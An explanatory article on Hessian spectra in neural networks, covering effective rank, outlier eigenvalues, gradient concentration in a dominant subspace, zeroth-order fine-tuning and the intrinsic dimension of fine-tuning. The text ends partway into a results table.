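# Low effective rank of loss Hessians in large neural networks and what it explains about optimisation

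## The Hessian, its spectrum and what "low effective rank" means

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to lower a loss function, which measures how badly the network does on a set of training examples. Large language models have billions of parameters, so training searches a space of billions of dimensions, and why it succeeds in reasonable time is an old question. One family of answers is based on the shape of the loss. Around a trained network, the loss seems to curve sharply along a few directions and hardly at all along the rest. If so, the search may be much easier than the number of parameters suggests. Researchers usually describe this shape by saying that the Hessian has low effective rank.

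### The gradient and the Hessian

The gradient is a vector of the slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly takes short steps in the opposite direction. Each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − ηg, where g is the gradient and η is a number called the learning rate. Computing g on the whole training set is slow, so most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates g from a small random batch of examples at each step. Backpropagation, the algorithm normally used to compute the slopes, finds all of them in one backward pass through the network's layers.

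The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along parameter i changes as parameter j moves. Any small move δ in the parameters changes the loss by about g·δ + ½δᵀHδ, where g is the gradient, the first term is due to slope and the second is due to curvature.

*Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (Song, Ahn and Yun, 2024) uses a two-parameter example, the loss L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²). Its gradient is (1000x, y), and its Hessian has 1000 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The surface is a narrow valley, steep along x and gently sloped along y. If gradient descent starts at (1, 1) with a learning rate of 0.0001, each step multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.9999. After 100 steps x is nearly zero, while y is still 0.99 and needs nearly 7,000 steps to halve. A larger learning rate would shrink y faster.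 But above 0.002, which is 2 divided by the curvature of 1000, each step moves x past zero and leaves it farther away than before, so the size of x grows without limit. Because both parameters share one learning rate, the curvature along x limits how fast y can shrink.

To show the effect of gradient noise in SGD, Song and colleagues split the same loss L into two "training examples" with losses L + 100xy and L − 100xy, whose average is L. At the point (0, 0.5), on the valley floor, the true gradient has no x component. The gradient of each example has an x component of magnitude 50, with opposite signs that cancel on average. An SGD step uses only one of the two examples, so it moves the parameters some way up one wall of the valley or the other.

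In this example the valley runs along a coordinate axis. A real Hessian mixes the parameters, but because it is symmetric it always has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the mixing disappears. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The surface bends upwards if the eigenvalue is positive, as in a valley, downwards if it is negative, as on a ridge, and hardly at all if it is near zero. Researchers call directions with near-zero eigenvalues flat, but Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) point out in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* that low curvature does not imply zero slope, so a long, even hillside also counts as flat.

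The spectrum of the Hessian is the full list of its eigenvalues, and the sharpness is the largest of them. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) describes a persistent pattern in the spectra of trained networks, with a large bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few isolated outliers far above it. Networks that sort inputs into k classes typically have about k outliers. The eigenvectors of the top k eigenvalues span the dominant subspace, and everything perpendicular to it is the bulk subspace. In the two-parameter valley, with k = 1, the dominant subspace is the x axis and the bulk subspace is the y axis.

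### The puzzle

Zeroth-order optimisation trains a model without backpropagation. It shifts all the parameters by a small random vector, measures the loss, then shifts them the opposite way and measures again. The difference gives the slope along that direction, and the method takes a downhill step proportional to the slope. This saves memory. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports tests in which backpropagation needed up to twelve times as much memory as running the model. However, each pair of measurements yields only one number, while the gradient has as many unknown components as there are parameters. Averaged over many random directions, the estimate equals the gradient, but the squared length of a single estimate is on average about d times that of the gradient, where d is the number of parameters, and nearly all of the excess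 is noise.

In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) studied convex problems, in which the loss has a single basin. The error after k steps is proportional to 1/√k with gradients and to √d/√k with pairs of loss values, where d is the number of parameters. Reaching the same error with loss values therefore takes about d times as many steps, or about a billion times as many for a model with a billion parameters. The paper also proves that no method that uses only loss values can do better in the worst case, apart from constant and logarithmic factors.

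In practice, the slowdown is far smaller than the worst case. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned language models of 13, 30 and 66 billion parameters, that is, trained them further on particular tasks, in 20,000 zeroth-order steps. This was 32 times the 625 steps they used with backpropagation, whereas the worst case would allow for a ratio in the billions. The comparison is rough because the backpropagation runs used Adam, a more elaborate optimiser than SGD. On 7 of 11 tasks, the best zeroth-order variant for the 13-billion-parameter model came within one percentage point of backpropagation or beat it.

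Later work widened the gap. Evolution strategies (ES) are zeroth-order methods that test many randomly perturbed copies of a model at each step and average the perturbations, weighting each by the reward its copy received. Earlier implementations used 10,000 or more copies per step on models of at most a few million parameters. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters with 30 copies per step. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles in 500 steps of 30 copies each. The model improved even though, by their estimate, every update moved it about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as along the gradient.

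This is not a contradiction, because a worst-case theorem covers every loss function that meets its assumptions, and language model losses may have some property that makes them much easier to optimise than the worst case. Malladi and colleagues proposed that this property is low effective rank, and derived a bound in which the slowdown depends on the effective rank instead of the number of parameters. Whether this bound helps depends on exactly how effective rank is defined.

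### Four ways to count dimensions

The exact rank of a Hessian is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (2021) gives formulas for this rank in deep linear networks, which are simplified networks that mathematicians can analyse fully, and interprets it as an effective number of parameters. Exact rank is a crude description of a spectrum because it counts an eigenvalue of one trillionth the same as one of a thousand.

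The effective rank of a matrix is its trace, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues, divided by its largest eigenvalue, so larger eigenvalues count for more. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) sets out its basic properties. The effective rank is at least 1 and at most the exact rank, and multiplying the matrix by a constant doesn't change it. It equals the full dimension only when the loss curves equally in every direction.

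This ratio has a direct meaning for methods that perturb parameters at random. If independent noise of standard deviation σ is added to every parameter, the slope term averages to zero and, as Dailey and colleagues derive, the curvature term adds ½σ² times the trace to the loss on average. For a move of length σ along the sharpest direction alone, the curvature term adds ½σ² times the largest eigenvalue. The effective rank is the first amount divided by the second.

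The definition assumes that the matrix is positive semi-definite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. Otherwise negative curvatures would cancel positive ones in the sum, and a strongly curved surface could have a trace of zero. Real Hessians have negative eigenvalues, and *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) reports extremely large ones in a 120-billion-parameter language model. Theorists therefore use the effective rank of a second, positive semi-definite matrix that bounds the Hessian. Malladi and colleagues require this matrix to bound the Hessian from above in a neighbourhood of the current parameters. Zhang, Bingcong Li and colleagues (2023), in *DPZERO*, a study of fine-tuning under privacy constraints, require a bound on both sides and everywhere.

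The participation ratio is the squared trace divided by the trace of the squared matrix, or (Σλ)²/Σλ², where λ are the eigenvalues. *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021) suggests it as a rule of thumb for the number of outliers in a small network where no clear gap separates the outliers from the bulk. It equals both the effective rank and the exact rank when all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal.

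Intrinsic dimension is defined by a training experiment rather than by the Hessian's spectrum. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018), Chunyuan Li, Farkhoor and colleagues fix the starting parameters, draw a random low-dimensional subspace through that point, and train the network only within that subspace. They then enlarge the subspace until the trained network reaches 90% of the score from ordinary training. The dimension at which this first happens is the intrinsic dimension, or d90. For example, if ordinary training gives 85% accuracy, the threshold is 76.5%.

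Exact rank, effective rank and participation ratio are properties of a matrix, in this case the network's Hessian at one setting of the parameters, so they can change during training. Intrinsic dimension is a property of a training task, and its definition doesn't involve curvature. It depends on the network, the data, the starting point and the choice of 90% as the performance threshold.

These numbers are easy to confuse because they can coincide. Chunyuan Li and colleagues illustrate intrinsic dimension with a toy problem of 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100, where the first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. There are only ten constraints, so the intrinsic dimension is 10. The Hessian of the squared error has ten equal non-zero eigenvalues and 990 zeros, so its exact rank, effective rank and participation ratio are also 10.

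Two papers can both report a low "effective rank", or a small "intrinsic dimension", and mean different quantities. In statistics, "effective rank" usually means the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue, as *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) notes, and the convergence bound for zeroth-order training uses the same ratio. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, also use the term for the participation ratio, and Dailey and colleagues use it only for the participation ratio. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* calls the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue the "intrinsic dimension" of a matrix, and Zhang and colleagues use both terms for it.

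### Ten outliers among a billion eigenvalues

The counts differ on a less tidy spectrum. For example, a billion-parameter model might have a Hessian with ten eigenvalues of 1 and the rest at one millionth. A plot of the spectrum would show ten outliers and a spike at zero, and most people would call the matrix nearly rank ten.

The ten outliers contribute 10 to the trace, and the bulk contributes a billion times one millionth, or 1,000, so the trace is 1,010. The effective rank is the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue, which is 1, so it is also 1,010. The participation ratio is the square of the trace divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The outliers contribute 10 to that sum and the bulk only 0.001, so the ratio is 1,010² / 10.001, or about 102,000. The exact rank is a billion. Bartlett and colleagues proved that, in general, the participation ratio lies between the effective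 rank and its square, which here are 1,010 and about 1,020,000.

So directions a million times flatter than the outliers supply 99% of the trace, purely by force of numbers. The result is also very sensitive to how flat they are:

| Each bulk eigenvalue | Bulk's share of the trace | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Exact rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 billionth | 9% | 11 | 12 | 1 billion |
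| 1 hundred-millionth | 50% | 20 | 40 | 1 billion |
| 1 millionth | 99% | 1,010 | 102,000 | 1 billion |
| 1 hundred-thousandth | 99.9% | 10,010 | 9.9 million | 1 billion |

All five spectra have ten outliers and would look identical on an ordinary plot, so counting outliers cannot establish a low effective rank. Malladi and colleagues write that the number of outliers is an upper bound on the effective rank, but this is false in every row except the first. A set of k outliers adds at most k to the effective rank, and the bulk adds the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. The bulk's contribution is negligible only if its eigenvalues are so close to zero that their sum is small compared with the largest eigenvalue, despite their number. If the slowdown of zeroth-order training is proportional to the effective rank, confusing an effective rank of 10 with one of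 1,010 makes the predicted training time wrong by a factor of about 100.

A spectrum without outliers can also have a low effective rank. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a spectrum in which the i-th eigenvalue is the largest one divided by i. The eigenvalues decrease smoothly, with no gap and none equal to zero, yet the effective rank grows only with the logarithm of the dimension and is about 21 for a billion parameters.

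The ratio can also fall simply because the largest eigenvalue grows. If one of the ten outliers rises from 1 to 100 and nothing else changes, the effective rank drops from 1,010 to about 11, although no direction has become flatter and a random perturbation now raises the loss slightly more than before. SGD itself would have to take smaller steps on this sharper surface, so a method that is only 11 times slower than SGD may still be slow.

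### Where the explanations differ

Gur-Ari and colleagues found that the gradient moves almost entirely into the dominant subspace early in training, and suggested that learning may happen mostly there. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, argue that fine-tuning is easy because a pretrained model needs few free parameters to learn a new task, about 200 in their best-known case. Malladi and colleagues argue that the Hessian's low effective rank matters most, because it makes the speed of convergence independent of the number of parameters. Song and colleagues hold that learning happens in the bulk subspace, since in their experiments the loss stopped falling when they confined updates to the dominant subspace and kept falling when they removed the dominant component from the updates.

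The first and last of these positions directly contradict each other. The other disagreements are about whether one count can be inferred from another. Malladi and colleagues did not measure the effective rank of a large language model, because they considered the computation too demanding. They relied on earlier studies of other networks, which leaves open whether the effective rank is small in large language models. They also cited the 200-parameter result, but that is an intrinsic dimension, and it is unclear whether success in a small random subspace implies anything about the trace of a Hessian. Even if the effective rank is low, it still has to be shown that this explains the number of steps zeroth-order methods take in practice. Low effective rank may also have little bearing on ordinary training, where backpropagation computes the whole gradient at once and the optimiser does not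 need to estimate it from random perturbations.

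## The view that gradient descent stays in a few high-curvature directions

A network may have millions of parameters and a loss that curves sharply in only ten directions. If the gradient also lies almost entirely in those ten directions, gradient descent may in effect be searching a ten-dimensional space, which would explain why the millions of other dimensions do so little harm. The evidence for this view dates mostly from 2016 to 2020 and comes from image classifiers and artificial data sets that are tiny by today's standards.

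### Why there are about as many outliers as classes

Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, computed every Hessian eigenvalue for networks of roughly 4,000 to 5,500 parameters. Each network had to identify which of k clusters a random point came from, with k between 2 and 50. In the main plots the number of large eigenvalues equals k exactly, but across the full set of runs it is only about k. For one ten-class network, a threshold chosen by eye gave 15 large eigenvalues, while a rule that put the cut-off at the widest gap gave only 2.

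They also held the data fixed and enlarged the network. With 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they widened the hidden layer from 10 units to 70. The largest eigenvalues barely changed, and the extra parameters only added to the bulk. This suggests that the number of sharp directions depends on the task and not on the size of the model.

The chain rule helps to explain both results. For a network with a single output f, the Hessian of the loss ℓ on one example is

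ℓ″(f) ∇f ∇fᵀ + ℓ′(f) ∇²f

The first term, the Gauss-Newton part, combines the curvature of the loss with respect to the output, ℓ″, with the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters, ∇f. The second term, the remainder, is the curvature of the network's output multiplied by the slope of the loss. The Hessian of the training loss is the average of this sum over all examples.

For a single example, the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian has curvature in only one direction, along ∇f. A thousand examples could therefore give it up to a thousand non-zero eigenvalues, however many parameters the network has. But if the examples within each class are similar, their ∇f vectors are nearly the same, which leaves only about k distinct directions, one per class. Sagun and colleagues argued that the rest of the Hessian should be negligible late in training, assuming that the slopes ℓ′ are uncorrelated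 with the curvatures ∇²f and so average out.

Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, tested this on full-sized image networks, including VGG11, which has 28 million parameters. On data sets with ten classes, VGG11's spectrum had about ten outliers. Removing the Gauss-Newton part from the Hessian eliminated the outliers, while removing the remainder eliminated most of the bulk. Sagun and colleagues were therefore right about where the outliers come from, but the remainder was never negligible, and late in training it was sometimes much larger than the Gauss-Newton part. The remainder also complicates the idea of effective rank, because in one network that Papyan examined closely, its positive and negative eigenvalues mirrored each other almost perfectly and would cancel in the trace.

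A second paper, *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020), attributed the outliers to particular averages of gradients. The Gauss-Newton part is a weighted average over examples and all their possible labels. For a picture of a cat, one computes the gradient that each possible label, such as "dog", would produce, and weights it by the probability the network gives that label. Averaging over all cat pictures and all wrong labels gives the mean gradient for the class "cat".

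With ten classes there are ten class means, which produce the ten outlier eigenvalues. Another 90 finer averages each cover one pairing of a true class with a different label, such as cats labelled as dogs. Their deviations from the class means span up to 80 further directions and produce a second, lower cluster of eigenvalues. Differences between individual images of the same class, such as two cats, produce the bulk of the Gauss-Newton part. Papyan checked this on a VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, by removing each component in turn and found that the matching cluster vanished.

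Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, extended the measurements to ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, and tracked the spectrum through training. After the first 1% of steps, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero. The outliers stood far above the bulk in networks without batch normalisation, a common component that rescales the signals inside a network using the mean and variance of the current batch. Adding it kept the largest eigenvalue much closer to the rest.

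In a trained 32-layer network without batch normalisation, the bulk of Hessian eigenvalues in a narrow band around zero contributed almost half of the sum of all eigenvalues' absolute values. The effective rank computed from this sum is therefore about twice what the larger eigenvalues alone would give.

### The gradient moves into the dominant subspace

Sharp curvature in ten directions doesn't by itself confine training to them, because a flat direction can still have a slope. Gur-Ari and colleagues therefore measured where the gradient points. They projected the gradient g onto the dominant subspace, taking k to be the number of classes. Calling the projection g_top, they defined the fraction

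f_top = ‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖²

This fraction is 1 if the gradient lies entirely in the dominant subspace and 0 if it lies entirely in the bulk subspace. For a random direction, it would average k divided by the number of parameters.

They used SGD to train a small fully connected network on MNIST and two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a simple one and the deeper ResNet-18. The MNIST network had two hidden layers of 100 units and about 90,000 parameters, so a random direction would score about 0.0001. Each training step used a small batch of examples, but they measured g and H on the whole training set.

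In all three networks, f_top began low and rose close to 1 early in training. In the MNIST network, the top 20 eigenvectors held 20% of the squared gradient before training and 94% after 50 steps. At that point the first ten eigenvectors, equal in number to the classes, held 93%, and the next ten held 1%.

Computing eigenvectors is expensive, so for a wider range of cases they used the cosine of the angle between g and Hg. Multiplying by H stretches each component of the gradient by its eigenvalue. If the bulk were perfectly flat, Hg would lie in the dominant subspace, and the cosine could not exceed the square root of f_top. Squaring the cosine then gives a minimum for f_top:

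| Data and set-up | Mean cosine late in training | Implied minimum f_top |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no hidden layers | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, with dropout, batch normalisation and an extra layer | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, trained with Adam | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| MNIST, random labels | 0.86 | 0.74 |

The gradient still concentrated in a few high-curvature directions when the network was trained on random labels. A network can only memorise random labels, since nothing in the images predicts them, so the concentration is not a sign that the network is learning something that will carry over to new images.

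Ghorbani and colleagues reproduced the effect in the 32-layer network without batch normalisation, where almost all of the gradient lay in the top ten directions. With batch normalisation, this concentration mostly disappeared. That seems to conflict with the cosine of 0.93 that Gur-Ari and colleagues reported for a network that also used batch normalisation. The two networks differed in other ways, and neither paper shows which result is typical.

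Gur-Ari and colleagues also tested whether the dominant subspace, spanned by the ten sharp directions, is stable over time, because training could still move through a very large space if it kept changing. They measured how much of each dominant eigenvector at a later step lay within the dominant subspace at an earlier step. From about step 100 onwards, this overlap stayed substantial, even across intervals much longer than 100 steps. The subspace spanned by the next ten eigenvectors did not show this stability. Individual eigenvectors within the dominant subspace sometimes rotated quickly, so only the subspace as a whole persists.

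This subspace also involves parameters throughout the network, not just a handful near the output. In the MNIST network, the sharpest eigenvector had non-zero entries in every layer, and those in the last layer were only about four times as large as typical ones in the first. The subspace's dimension depended on the labels. Relabelling the ten digits as odd or even left only two large eigenvalues.

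### A model that can be solved exactly

To show how this could come about, Gur-Ari and colleagues analysed a classifier with two classes and no hidden layers. In the simplest version all the examples of a class are identical, so there are only two distinct data points, μ₁ and μ₂. The classifier has one weight vector for each class, θ₁ and θ₂, and the loss is

L = ½ log(1 + exp((θ₂ − θ₁)·μ₁)) + ½ log(1 + exp((θ₁ − θ₂)·μ₂))

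The loss depends on the weights only through two numbers, (θ₁ − θ₂)·μ₁ and (θ₁ − θ₂)·μ₂. If each data point has 1,000 coordinates, the model has 2,000 parameters, and moving along any of the 1,998 remaining directions leaves the loss unchanged. The Hessian therefore has rank 2, and the gradient always lies in the span of the two directions that change the loss.

The researchers then made the model more realistic by spreading the examples of each class slightly around their centre. This gave the bulk small non-zero eigenvalues, but in simulations the gradient still moved into the dominant subspace. With ten classes and no spread, the loss has 90 directions that are not flat, and ten of them come to dominate during training. Papyan later found the same division into ten and 80 in VGG11.

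In real networks, the share of the gradient in the sharp directions grows during training, which the simple valley model does not explain. In that model the share should shrink, because gradient descent reduces the gradient fastest in the sharp directions. In the two-parameter valley described earlier, the sharp direction holds over 99.99% of the squared gradient at the start and less than 0.1% after 100 steps.

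Gur-Ari and colleagues reply that the bulk directions in their model are exactly flat, so the gradient has no component along them, and that the linear approximation behind the objection may fail late in training. The first point holds for the model but is weaker for a real network, where the loss does slope along the bulk. Ghorbani and colleagues explain the concentration differently. They analysed a valley-shaped loss with noisy gradients and found that the gradient concentrates in the outlier directions because noise keeps pushing the parameters up the steep walls, where the slope is large. On this account, the concentration is partly a by-product of noise, so it is weaker evidence of where useful progress happens.

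### Gradient noise lies in the same directions

Xinyan Li, Gu and colleagues (2019) studied the gradient noise in SGD directly in *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets*. SGD's steps depend on how the gradients of single examples are distributed. The second moment M summarises this distribution as the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ, where gᵢ is the gradient on example i. The top eigenvectors of M are the directions in which the single-example gradients are largest. Most classifiers use the loss −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct label. For this loss, the Hessian H equals M minus a residual, which is the average over examples of the second derivatives of p divided by p.

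According to statistical theory, if the model exactly matched the process that generated the data, the residual would average to zero over infinitely many examples, and H would equal M. Some earlier work had assumed that this roughly holds near the end of training.

Xinyan Li and colleagues tested the assumption on artificial data with 2 or 10 classes, 100 training points and networks of about 1,000 parameters. They used batches of 5 or 50 examples and repeated each experiment 10,000 times. They also trained larger networks, with up to 184,000 parameters on MNIST and 1.1 million on CIFAR-10, using batches of 64 to 512.

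On the easy ten-class task the network fitted every example, so the single-example gradients and M shrank towards zero, but the Hessian and the residual did not. When the researchers replaced 15% of the labels with random ones, M kept a few sizeable eigenvalues, but they were at least ten times smaller than the Hessian's largest. Even so, the top ten eigenvectors of the two matrices spanned almost the same subspace throughout training on the artificial data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ghorbani and colleagues found a similar overlap in their 32-layer network, where 99% of the Hessian's outlier subspace lay within that of the gradients.

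Xinyan Li and colleagues work through ordinary linear regression, which shows how the Hessian and M can share directions but differ so much in size. Apart from constants, the Hessian is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the inputs xᵢ. M is the average of the same matrices, each multiplied by the squared error on that example. As the errors approach zero, so does M, but it is still a combination of the same matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ.

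This finding supports the small-subspace view, because it extends the result from the full gradient to the noisy gradients that SGD follows. Xinyan Li and colleagues suggest that SGD is picking up information about curvature. But the finding also means that the signal and the noise lie in the same few directions, so a large movement in those directions may not be progress. Late in training on the ten-class data with random labels, successive stochastic gradients were on average roughly perpendicular to each other, which suggests that SGD was not moving steadily in one direction.

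### What the measurements showed and what was inferred

The measurements show where the gradient points at each step and that the dominant subspace changes slowly. From these, Gur-Ari and colleagues inferred that "learning may happen in a tiny, slowly-evolving subspace". Their argument considers a single step with a small learning rate η. A full gradient step lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², while a step along g_top alone lowers it by about η‖g_top‖², which is f_top times as much. If f_top is 0.93, the restricted step achieves 93% of the decrease. They suggested that learning in this subspace might help explain why networks train so well on a loss with no simple bowl shape, since all the curvatures within the subspace are positive and the loss is bowl-shaped there.

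Most of each step can lie in the dominant subspace even if most of the net movement over many steps does not. Suppose that every step has length 1 and that 99% of its squared length is in the dominant subspace, but that this component reverses direction each time, as it would if the parameters were bouncing between the walls of a valley. The other 1% comes from a component of length 0.1 (the square root of 0.01) that always points the same way along the valley floor. After 100 steps, the movement across the valley has cancelled out, and the parameters have moved 10 units along the floor. The measured f_top would be 0.99 at every step, although all the net movement was in the bulk subspace.

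Gur-Ari and colleagues did not train a network using g_top alone. They noted that this might change the spectrum or make the dominant subspace start to move, and left the question to further study. Song and colleagues later ran that experiment, and the result contradicts the inference.

Ghorbani and colleagues had already drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same concentration. In their 32-layer network without batch normalisation, the gradient was almost perpendicular to the straight line from the current parameters to where training ended. They concluded that outliers slow training because they pull the gradient away from the flatter directions, where much of the remaining distance lies. To test this, they changed batch normalisation to use statistics from the whole data set instead of each batch. The outliers returned and training became much slower, although the largest eigenvalue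 stayed roughly the same. The change may have affected training in other ways, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a strong dominant subspace makes training easy.

### Later evidence from transformers

The results carry over only partly to modern language models, which are transformers, a different architecture from these image classifiers. The most direct replication, in *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024), examined three pretrained language models during fine-tuning. RoBERTa and GPT-2 Large sorted pairs of sentences into three classes, and BART summarised news articles. RoBERTa had six outliers, where the class-counting rule predicts two or three. The share of the gradient aligned with the outliers was 27% for RoBERTa, 35% for GPT-2 Large and 8% for BART. These shares are far above what a random direction would give,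 but most of the gradient lay outside the outliers' directions, so even over a single step the outlier directions would account for only a minority of the decrease in loss.

Evidence that the sharp directions are stable has held up somewhat better. *Taming Curvature* (2026) reports exact Hessians for a four-layer transformer, in which the sharpest eigenvector usually turned by less than 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, between successive measurements. It occasionally jumped, and 16 turns of 0.1 radians in the same direction would add up to a right angle, so this shows slow drift rather than a fixed direction. *From Low Rank Gradient Subspace Stabilization to Low-Rank Weights* (2024) proves that the top eigenspaces stabilise during training, under standard assumptions. The proof relies on the parameters slowing down, so it has little bearing on the early and middle stages, when most of the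 learning happens. The same paper finds that in the language model LLaMA2-7B, the gap between large and small eigenvalues is clear in some weight matrices and much less so in others.

*Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement* (2026) shows experimentally that, for individual weight matrices in language models, the main directions of the gradient cover most of the sharpest Hessian directions. This result is weaker than that of Gur-Ari and colleagues, because a gradient can cover the sharp directions and still have much of its length outside them.

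The explanation for the number of outliers is also less helpful for language models. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) notes that the Hessian reduces to its Gauss-Newton part when a model's predicted probabilities exactly match the true ones, but treats the idea that a transformer's sharpest directions correspond to useful patterns in text as an untested hypothesis. Next-token prediction is a classification task in which each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the vocabulary is a class. Vocabularies usually contain tens of thousands of tokens, so if the rule of one outlier per class held, the dominant subspace would have tens of thousands of dimensions instead of ten.

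## The view that fine-tuning needs only a few hundred free parameters

Gur-Ari and colleagues measured where the gradient points during unrestricted training. A more drastic way to count the directions training needs is to block most of them and see whether it still works. Chunyuan Li and colleagues did this with small networks in 2018, and Aghajanyan and colleagues did it with pretrained language models in 2020. In the best-known language model result, fine-tuning needed only about 200 free parameters, and by 2026 other researchers were fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model with 13. If fine-tuning needs so few free parameters, its success in a space of billions of dimensions is less surprising. But the number needed depends heavily on the model, the task and what counts as success.

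### Training inside a random subspace

Chunyuan Li and colleagues start from a network's initial parameters θ₀, a list of D numbers, and never change them. They draw a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, scale each column to length 1, and keep that fixed too. The network's parameters are then

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where z is a list of d numbers that all start at zero. Training adjusts only z. Backpropagation computes the gradient g as usual, and Pᵀg gives the slopes along the d permitted directions. If d is 2, the network can move only on a random plane through its starting point, and changing either number in z shifts every parameter at once. The researchers then raise d until the score passes the 90% mark, which gives d90.

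A small d can be enough because the subspace only has to cross the set of parameter settings that solve the task. In three dimensions, a random plane almost always crosses a given line, while a random line almost always misses it. In general, if the solutions form a flat set of s dimensions, a random subspace needs D − s dimensions to reach it. A low intrinsic dimension therefore means that the solution set has nearly as many dimensions as the full parameter space, not that only a few of the network's parameters matter.

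*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) makes this picture precise by defining intrinsic dimension as the smallest dimension at which a random plane meets the solution set with probability one. Taken strictly, this definition gives any bounded solution set (one that fits inside some ball) the full intrinsic dimension D, because a random plane of any lower dimension has some chance of missing it. The experimental version avoids this problem by accepting imperfect solutions.

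Researchers must choose how imperfect a solution may be. Chunyuan Li and colleagues first tried to match the full score, but got erratic results. Matching a well-tuned network sometimes took nearly D dimensions. In other cases, the restriction itself reduced overfitting and raised the score slightly, and the required dimension dropped sharply. They settled on 90% of the full score as a compromise between good solutions and stable measurements.

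### Results for networks trained from scratch

| Task | Network | Parameters | d90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST | LeNet (convolutional) | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST, random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet (convolutional) | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet (convolutional) | 280,000 | 20,000 to 50,000 |
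| ImageNet | SqueezeNet (convolutional) | 1,248,424 | Over 500,000 |

For the fully connected MNIST network, the d90 of 750 is 0.4% of the parameters. Chunyuan Li and colleagues also trained 20 such networks with one to five hidden layers of 50 to 400 units. The parameter count varied by a factor of 24, but d90 varied by a factor of only 1.33. Each extra parameter seems to add one redundant dimension and almost nothing to what the network has to learn. Similarly, Sagun and colleagues found that widening a network adds to the bulk of the Hessian's spectrum and leaves the outliers almost unchanged.

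The other results in the table support the view less well. With random labels, d90 rises to 190,000, or 3.8 numbers for each of the 50,000 images. The researchers measured accuracy on the training images in this case, because random labels can't be predicted. On ImageNet, SqueezeNet reached only 34% accuracy with 500,000 dimensions, 40% of its total, which is well short of the 50% threshold. Ordinary training reached 55.5%.

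A network's d90 depends heavily on its baseline score. ResNet has the highest d90 of the three CIFAR-10 networks because its baseline score is much higher, which raises the threshold it has to reach. It needed only 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions to reach LeNet's threshold, fewer than LeNet itself.

### Two hundred numbers for a language model

Aghajanyan and colleagues asked why ordinary gradient descent can fine-tune a model with hundreds of millions of parameters on a few thousand examples without overfitting badly. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that each come in base and large sizes. One task, MRPC, is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and it has about 3,700 training pairs. The other, QQP, is to judge the same for two questions, and it has about 363,000.

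The random matrix P was the main obstacle. RoBERTa-Large has about 355 million parameters, so with d = 1,000 the matrix would contain 355 billion numbers and take up 1.42 terabytes. The researchers used the Fastfood transform, which approximates a dense random matrix with a series of simple operations. It flips the signs of the inputs at random, mixes them through a fixed pattern of sums and differences, shuffles them, multiplies each by a random number, and mixes them again. It stores only the random signs, the shuffle and the multipliers, so memory grows with D rather than with D times d. Chunyuan Li and colleagues had estimated that for a network of 60 million parameters, one forward and backward pass through a dense projection would take over an hour, compared with less than a second with Fastfood.

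Aghajanyan and colleagues used two versions of the method. The plain one, which they call DID (direct intrinsic dimension), treats the network as one long list of parameters. The other, SAID (structure-aware intrinsic dimension), gives each layer i its own trainable scale λᵢ:

θᵢ = θ₀,ᵢ + λᵢ(Pz)ᵢ

Here the subscript i denotes the parameters of layer i. The scales, one for each layer, let training make large changes in the layers that matter for the task and small ones elsewhere. They count towards the total d, so with m layers z has only d − m entries. The output layer that fine-tuning adds to the model also counts towards the total. For each model and task, the researchers tried 100 values of d between 10 and 10,000, with four learning rates for each value.

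| Model | MRPC, SAID | MRPC, DID | QQP, SAID | QQP, DID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
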